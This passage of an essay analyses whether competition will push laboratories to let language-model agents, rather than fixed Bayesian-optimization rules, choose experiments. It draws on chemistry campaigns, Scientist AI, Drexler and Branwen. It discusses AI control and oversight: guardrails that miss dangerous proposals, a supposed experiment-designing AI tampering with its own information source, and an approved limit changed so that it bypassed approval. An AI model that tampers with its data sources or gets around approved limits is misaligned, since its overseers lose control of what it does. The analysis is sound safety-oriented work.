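The best angle fell from 71.4° with the starting mixtures to 68.1° with Bayesian optimization. For the last experiment, the agent chose the mixture itself, combining the highest possible amount of ethanol with the best amount of SDS found so far, and the angle fell to 67.8°. The agent's choice therefore contributed 0.3° of the total 3.6° improvement, and one measurement isn't enough to tell whether that difference was real.

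The agent's interpretation was more useful than its final choice. The agent concluded that these two ingredients probably couldn't reach 65° and recommended repeating the measurements and changing the ingredients. An acquisition rule would have kept proposing mixtures within the same limits. An agent can give this kind of advice without choosing the experiments, since a person can decide whether to act on it.

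### Flow chemistry with an existing baseline

The second campaign used RoboChem-Flex, a system that pumps chemicals through a reactor under light. The campaign aimed to attach a trifluoromethyl group to a molecule. The program could vary seven settings, including the catalyst, the light intensity and how long the chemicals stayed in the reactor.

La Agente Óptima chose six varied starting experiments, the best of which had a yield of 30.0%. Bayesian optimization then chose 14 experiments, aiming for both high yield and low use of materials and light. These raised the best yield to 48.5%. When the operator asked for yield alone, the agent transferred the earlier results to a new campaign, and the first of three further experiments reached 58.8%. The total of 23 valid experiments excludes another three runs that had analytical failures.

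The agent also helped interpret an unclear measurement. The measured yield of the first experiment was exactly zero, which could have meant that the reaction had failed or that the instrument had missed the product. At the operator's request, the agent examined the raw spectrum, found no peak where the product should have been, and judged that the zero was real. Separate software on the robot's computer checked every proposed experiment against the equipment's limits, and a technician had to confirm the arrangement of vials before the chemistry could start. These checks would work the same way whichever selector proposed the experiment.

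Möller and colleagues compare this campaign with a human-directed one on the same reaction and equipment, which also used Bayesian optimization.

| | La Agente Óptima | Human-directed campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 23 | 50 |
| Best yield | 58.8% | 70.9% |
| Best yield with equal use of consumables | 58.8% | 63.9% |
| Experiments with zero yield | 2 | 27 |

The human-directed campaign found a higher yield than the agent's campaign, even with equal use of materials. This comparison puts the agent at a disadvantage because only three of its experiments aimed purely at yield. The agent's campaign had far fewer failures, and its best conditions used reagents more efficiently. The informed starting experiments may explain some of this, but so may other differences in how people and the agent set up the campaigns. Each campaign also ran only once. Since Bayesian optimization chose most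 of the agent's experiments and also guided the human-directed campaign, the comparison is mainly between two ways of setting up and supervising a fixed rule.

The agent's campaign cost 13% less in total, mostly because it stopped after 23 experiments, but almost twice as much per experiment ($0.87 \div 0.46 \approx 1.9$). Because flow chemistry is inexpensive, language-model use was the largest expense at $109.55, more than the chemistry itself. It cost $4.76 per valid experiment, compared with 14 cents per mixture in the dye study, where the agent handled only the selection step. The contact-angle campaign cost $15.45. An extra $4.76 would hardly matter in a materials trial, which Yu and colleagues estimate costs hundreds to thousands of dollars.

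## Would competition move the choice into the model?

Some safety proposals would let a capable AI system predict and advise while people or a bounded procedure decide which experiments to run. These proposals can work only if laboratories that follow them don't fall far behind those that let the AI system decide.

### Proposals that separate prediction from action

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues describe one such design, Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Scientist AI explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. It assigns probabilities to theories that could explain the data and suggests experiments that would help distinguish between them. People then carry out or simulate those experiments and add the results to the data.

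The score for an experiment is its expected information gain. With $\theta$ standing for the true theory, this can also be written as

$$\mathrm{EIG}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta, y}\left[\log \frac{p(y \mid \theta, x)}{p(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Suppose two theories are equally likely, and a solution turns blue 90% of the time under one and 10% of the time under the other. A result that fits the true theory contributes $\ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.59$, and a misleading one contributes $\ln(0.1/0.5) = -1.61$. The gain is the average of these, weighted by how often each result occurs: $0.9 \times 0.59 - 0.1 \times 1.61 = 0.37$.

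Nobody can calculate the information gain for every possible experiment when there are too many to list. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose two additional neural networks. One estimates the information gain from a description of the experiment. Each of its training examples is made by sampling an experiment, then a relevant theory, then an outcome that the theory predicts, and recording the logarithm in the formula. The other network, the experiment generator, learns to propose experiments more often when their estimated gain is high.

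The generator is therefore a learned policy, not a fixed rule, so a person can't read off how it chooses. But a separate check, called a guardrail, estimates the probability that a proposed experiment violates at least one plausible interpretation of the safety requirements, and rejects the proposal if that probability is too high.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) expects advanced AI to take the form of many services with bounded tasks instead of one general agent. In engineering design, for example, one component would turn a conversation into specifications, and another would generate, simulate and score candidate designs. He expects competition to force people to hand over decisions where seconds count, as in missile defense or financial trading. For slower decisions, he argues that a system able to make excellent choices could instead suggest excellent options, and little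 would be lost by having a person choose among them.

Choosing experiments partly resembles both cases. A campaign may need hundreds of choices, but when each experiment takes hours, there is time to check every choice. Drexler's argument also requires that whoever picks from the list can recognize a good option. If a model lists ten catalysts with true yields between 60% and 90%, a poor selection rule can still pick the worst one.

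### Branwen's argument for agents

Gwern Branwen takes the opposite view in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. In his terms, a tool AI only informs people, while an agent AI acts. He argues that agents will displace tools because they are worth more economically and because acting makes them more intelligent.

The economic argument is that human approval slows the process down. If approval takes a share $s$ of the total time, speeding up all the other steps can make the process at most $1/s$ times as fast. For example, if a person causes half the delay in a trading system, speeding up the rest can at most double its speed.

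This matters less in a laboratory, where other delays are often much longer. The flow-chemistry campaign of Möller and colleagues lasted 128 hours, and the equipment was idle for 94 of them, mostly overnight and during a stop to prepare hardware. All the language-model and tool work took 2 hours and 16 minutes, less than 2% of the total. The argument also concerns human approval, and a fixed rule can run without approval of each experiment just as an agent can.

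Branwen also argues that a system learns more when it chooses its own data. One of his examples is a simple problem in which this reduces the number of measurements needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ from the order of $1/\varepsilon$ to the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Suppose a material changes phase somewhere within a range of 100 degrees. Finding the transition to within one degree takes on the order of 100 measurements at random temperatures, but only seven if each measurement halves the remaining range.

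But halving the range is a fixed rule. Most of Gwern's examples from experimental design compare a procedure that adapts to results with one that doesn't, and Bayesian optimization adapts after every result. His examples from neural networks are more relevant, because they compare handwritten procedures with learned ones. He expects the learned ones to perform better eventually, although he acknowledges they can need more data and much more computing to train.

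Branwen also offers a short proof that an agent should perform at least as well as a tool, because it can always limit itself to what the tool would do. He notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. In practice, agents don't always use a good tool well. La Agente Óptima, for example, did worse on the Ackley function when its language model called the optimizer step by step than when a program ran it.

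*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the companion website to the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that AI companies are trying to make their models more agentic because users want this and it makes business sense. Laboratories will therefore have capable agents, but they can still decide whether an agent chooses the experiments or only sets up a rule that chooses them.

### Four conditions for the pressure to be real

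Competition would push laboratories to let the model choose experiments only if all of these are true:

1. The fixed rule performs worse than the model.
2. The loss comes from who makes the final choice, not from knowledge that the rule lacks.
3. Nobody can supply that knowledge to the rule.
4. The loss is large enough for users to care.

Write $V_{\text{model}}$ for the average result when the model chooses, $V_{\text{rule}}$ for an ordinary fixed rule, and $V_{\text{informed}}$ for a fixed rule that has as much of the model's knowledge as people can give it. Then

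$$V_{\text{model}} - V_{\text{rule}} = (V_{\text{informed}} - V_{\text{rule}}) + (V_{\text{model}} - V_{\text{informed}})$$

Most benchmarks measure the total difference, $V_{\text{model}} - V_{\text{rule}}$. A laboratory can gain $V_{\text{informed}} - V_{\text{rule}}$ while keeping its rule, so only $V_{\text{model}} - V_{\text{informed}}$ creates pressure to let the model choose.

Fixed rules often perform worse than language models, at least with the settings researchers gave them. Language models did better on several of MacKnight and colleagues' recorded reactions, on all three of Qin and colleagues' dye targets, and in Edwards and colleagues' gene screens when compared with rules that had no data from earlier screens. But TPE tied with a code-editing agent over about 300 trials in Ferreira and colleagues' study, and Linear UCB found more hits than a Claude 4 Sonnet agent in Gupta and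 colleagues' comparison. When Brunzema and colleagues withheld the problem description, Ax performed about as well as Sara with Opus 4.8.

The evidence mostly suggests that the loss comes from missing knowledge rather than from the final choice. Sara's lead over Ax on the reaction formulas disappeared without the description, and about four-fifths of the agent's lead in *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO* depended on the names of the task and its variables. Two results point the other way, but both have complications. Cissé, Cooper and colleagues found that o3 alone beat a combined system on simulated hydrogen production, but the combined system had no information about what the variables were. Maraval and colleagues found that learning the selection step improved on expected improvement, but training their method, NAP, changed its predictions as well as its choices.

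People can supply knowledge to a fixed rule as good starting points, a region to search or a better description of the candidates. Ranković and Schwaller's fixed rule, for instance, found far more of the best reactions once a language model trained during the campaign supplied its features. Supplying knowledge is harder when people gain it during the campaign, as when Yeow and colleagues noticed split peaks on their detector's chart. The hardest case is an option that the search space doesn't contain, such as a new loss function in *Automating ML for Science*.

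A model could keep updating the rule's inputs as results arrive, but the more it narrows the options, the less the rule decides.

**Is the loss large enough to matter?** That depends on the price of an experiment. Suppose the rule needs $n_r$ experiments to reach a target and the agent needs $n_a$. Each experiment costs $c$, and the agent adds $a$ per experiment for the language model. The agent is cheaper if

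$$(n_r - n_a)\,c > n_a\,a$$

With $a = \$4.76$ and $n_a = 23$, as in the flow-chemistry campaign, the language model costs about $110. If an experiment costs $1,000, saving one pays for the model nine times over. If an experiment costs $5, the agent has to save at least 22 to break even. Time can matter even more, because saving four week-long experiments gets the result a month earlier.

Even a small advantage for the model over an informed rule could be decisive where experiments are slow and expensive, but nobody has measured that advantage cleanly. The benchmarks give strong reasons to use a language model's knowledge, but much weaker reasons to let it choose among known options.

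### Work that regret curves leave out

Someone also has to build the informed rule, and a laboratory may find it easier to let a model do everything. Möller and colleagues describe Bayesian optimization as hard for many scientists to deploy. Good software exists, but connecting it to instruments, choosing its settings and interpreting its progress usually takes programming and specialist knowledge.

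In a simulated search for organic laser materials, each molecule combined a cap, a bridge and a core from published catalogs. La Agente Óptima worked out how the fragments join and correctly reproduced all 1,129 molecules in a reference file. Previously, an expert had to identify the assembly rule, write a script and inspect the structures by hand.

The catalogs allow $42 \times 68 \times 162 = 462{,}672$ molecules. The campaign started with only 360 of them, chosen to favor small fragments, and later expanded to 2,592. Bayesian optimization selected candidates only from these sets, the first of which excluded more than 99.9% of the molecules. Restricting the candidates like this can affect the result more than the acquisition function does.

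A fixed rule also can't detect that its search space is badly defined. Another campaign looked for porous materials to separate xenon from krypton, using separate variables for the framework's overall pattern, its nodes and the links between them. Only 420 of the 2,800 combinations could be built. The agent noticed this and replaced the variables with a list of compatible combinations, keeping the successful results. The best score rose only from 0.487 to 0.502 over the whole study, but the agent avoided using more of the budget on impossible structures.

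In a search for phosphine ligands, the agent found that one objective was uninformative and recommended stopping when further calculations brought diminishing returns. An optimizer keeps suggesting candidates until its budget runs out or it meets a preset stopping rule.

Goals can also change during a campaign. Brunzema and colleagues let Sara revise which outcomes are objectives and which are constraints. A laboratory might start by maximizing yield and later decide to minimize cost while keeping yield above 80%. Some existing optimizers accept new preferences partway through, but only in a fixed format. Otherwise a person has to stop the program, save the data and set up the new problem.

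The agent can do all of these tasks without choosing experiments. It can define the search space, revise the goal and then let the acquisition rule choose the next experiment.

Saving staff time is a somewhat stronger reason to let the agent act. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026), an agent controlled measurements on an instrument that separates and identifies chemicals. It once went almost eight and a half hours without a message from a researcher, and in that time it submitted 13 samples and analyzed 16 results. A fixed rule could also have worked through the night, but only if a program had first turned each spectrum into a number. Such a program was feasible here, since a script that measured the peaks ranked the reaction conditions in the same order as the agent did.

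### Research without a list of candidates

The case for letting the model choose is strongest when nobody can list the options in advance. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* points out that people normally give a predictive model its problem, its representation of the data and its measure of success. An acquisition function is similarly limited because it can only rank experiments that someone or something has described to it.

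Open research doesn't necessarily need a language model. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* describes Adam, a robot that investigated gene functions in yeast. Adam expressed competing hypotheses in formal logic, chose experiments to distinguish them and updated their probabilities from the results. It made new discoveries years before modern language models existed. But its designers had provided the language for its hypotheses, and the problem of inventing concepts outside such a language remains unsolved.

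Equipment also limits the options. Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write in *Self-Building Labs* that an automated laboratory can run only the procedures its builders planned for, and that adding another usually takes specialists. Their agents build missing parts of the laboratory's software and teach its robots new skills, first in a simulated copy and then on the real equipment.

In one demonstration, the agents prepared 236 liquid-handling commands for making tiny semiconductor crystals, then moved the plate between instruments in 19 robotic stages. A person approved the plan first. The experiment varied three settings with four, three and four values, so all the combinations, at most 48, could fit on one 96-well plate. It therefore didn't need a clever rule for choosing what to test next, and the agents' contribution was to make the experiment possible.

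For open-ended work, a laboratory could use a generator like Scientist AI's, or have a language model propose a new list of experiments each round for a rule to rank. Neither approach has been compared directly with an agent that both invents experiments and chooses which ones to run. If competition moves the final choice into the model, the shift seems most likely to start in open-ended research.

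### Cost, repeatability and records

Language models add expense, but usually not enough to rule them out. Möller and colleagues' four computational campaigns, including those on phosphines and porous materials, each cost between $7.08 and $53.29 in model use. In the flow-chemistry campaign, the agent made 1,108 calls to its language models, yet the campaign cost less than the human-directed one.

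A fixed rule's choices are easier to reproduce. Given the same software version, data and random seed, the rule will normally make the same choice again. A company can update or withdraw a language model, which may be why Gupta and colleagues couldn't reproduce some of BioDiscoveryAgent's earlier results. In La Agente Óptima, the agent that writes the programs also keeps notes from earlier work, so the same request may produce a different program next month even if the model stays the same.

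Scientist AI is designed to have no such memory. Each query starts afresh, and identical queries give identical answers. This makes the system easier to check but less convenient for a long campaign, since someone has to supply the relevant history every time.

Records matter most where a laboratory has to justify its decisions. Drexler notes that law and institutional rules already require human oversight in parts of biomedical research, including clinical applications. An agent can leave a detailed record of its actions; Liu and colleagues, for example, store every tool call with its inputs and results. But an auditor can't recompute the agent's choices from such a record. For a laboratory that only wants a better dye, this limit may not be enough reason to pay a specialist to set up a rule.

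### What developers have built

Many of the systems that developers released or described in 2025 and 2026 give a language model more of the setup work, but the systems differ in who or what chooses the experiments.

| System | Work done by the language model | Who or what commits experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Ax and BayBE | None required | Fixed rule |
| La Agente Óptima | Writes, monitors and revises the campaign program | Mostly a fixed rule, occasionally the agent |
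| Sara | Configures the optimizer and reviews its proposals | Agent |
| Liu and colleagues' measurement agent | Interprets spectra and selects samples | Agent, within limits that a person approves |
| Self-building laboratory | Plans the experiment and builds missing procedures | Agent, after a person approves the plan |

Industry is involved in both approaches. BO-MCP, a service from Möller and coauthors, lets an agent use BayBE, an optimization package for experiments, or another optimizer through a standard interface. One of those coauthors is BayBE's lead author, who works at Merck KGaA, a German pharmaceutical and chemicals company. Meta has developed Ax and Sara.

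These systems show that developers can sell or share an agent for its convenience without letting it choose experiments. Most are research systems, though, and their existence doesn't show how many laboratories use them.

The measurement agent of Liu and colleagues is the clearest example of an agent with limited authority. Before a campaign, it drafts limits on the objective, the method, the samples it may use and the number of injections, each of which is one measurement of one sample. A researcher approves the limits, enables the agent and can stop it at any time. The agent can control the instrument only through requests, and the instrument software checks every one.

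Liu and colleagues' test had 28 wells, with six oxidants at four concentrations each and four controls. In the physical campaign, the researcher asked for all 28, so the agent decided only their order and which to repeat. Liu and colleagues then replayed the data and let the agent choose wells under a limited budget. The agent measured the best well at about its seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order.

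Random order is a weak baseline here. A person could write this rule in advance: measure each oxidant once at a random concentration, then measure the other three concentrations of the best oxidant. If the winning oxidant, potassium permanganate, leads at every concentration, the rule finds the best well in the first six injections with probability 1/4, on average at position 3.5. Otherwise it finds it at injection 7, 8 or 9. The average is

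$$\tfrac{1}{4} \times 3.5 + \tfrac{3}{4} \times 8 \approx 6.9$$

which is about the same as the agent's. So the result supports the system of limits, but it doesn't show that the agent had to choose the measurements.

### Unsafe objectives and candidates

A fixed rule can still optimize for a harmful goal. In the flow-chemistry campaign, La Agente Óptima wrote part of the objective itself, a "green score" that penalized catalyst, reagents and light. The score resembled ones that operators had designed for earlier campaigns, so it probably did no harm, but the rule would have optimized a badly chosen formula just as thoroughly.

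Information gain can also be a risky objective. Bengio and colleagues warn that a system designing experiments might tamper with the source of its information instead of learning about the intended question. They suggest excluding such actions from the experiments it may consider.

The list of candidates can matter more for safety than the method of choosing from it. Chemists reviewed the design of the 28-well screen before anyone ran it, so an agent that chose badly among those samples would mainly waste instrument time, and a fixed rule would add little protection. Yeow and colleagues' campaign allowed up to ten of 25 ingredients in a vial, which gives about 7.1 million possible sets of ingredients before counting different amounts. People can't review every set, so they have to rely on general limits or automatic screening.

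Screening can let dangerous proposals through. If a guardrail misses 1% of them and a generator makes 200, two will get through on average. A readable rule can help a supervisor investigate those two afterward, but it doesn't make them less dangerous.

Limits also need protection from informal changes. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher in Liu and colleagues' study raised the maximum number of injections from 20 to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went directly into the campaign record, bypassing approval. The extra injections were harmless, but a limit on a toxic reagent could have been changed the same way, and a fixed rule that read its limits from that record would also have followed the changed limit.
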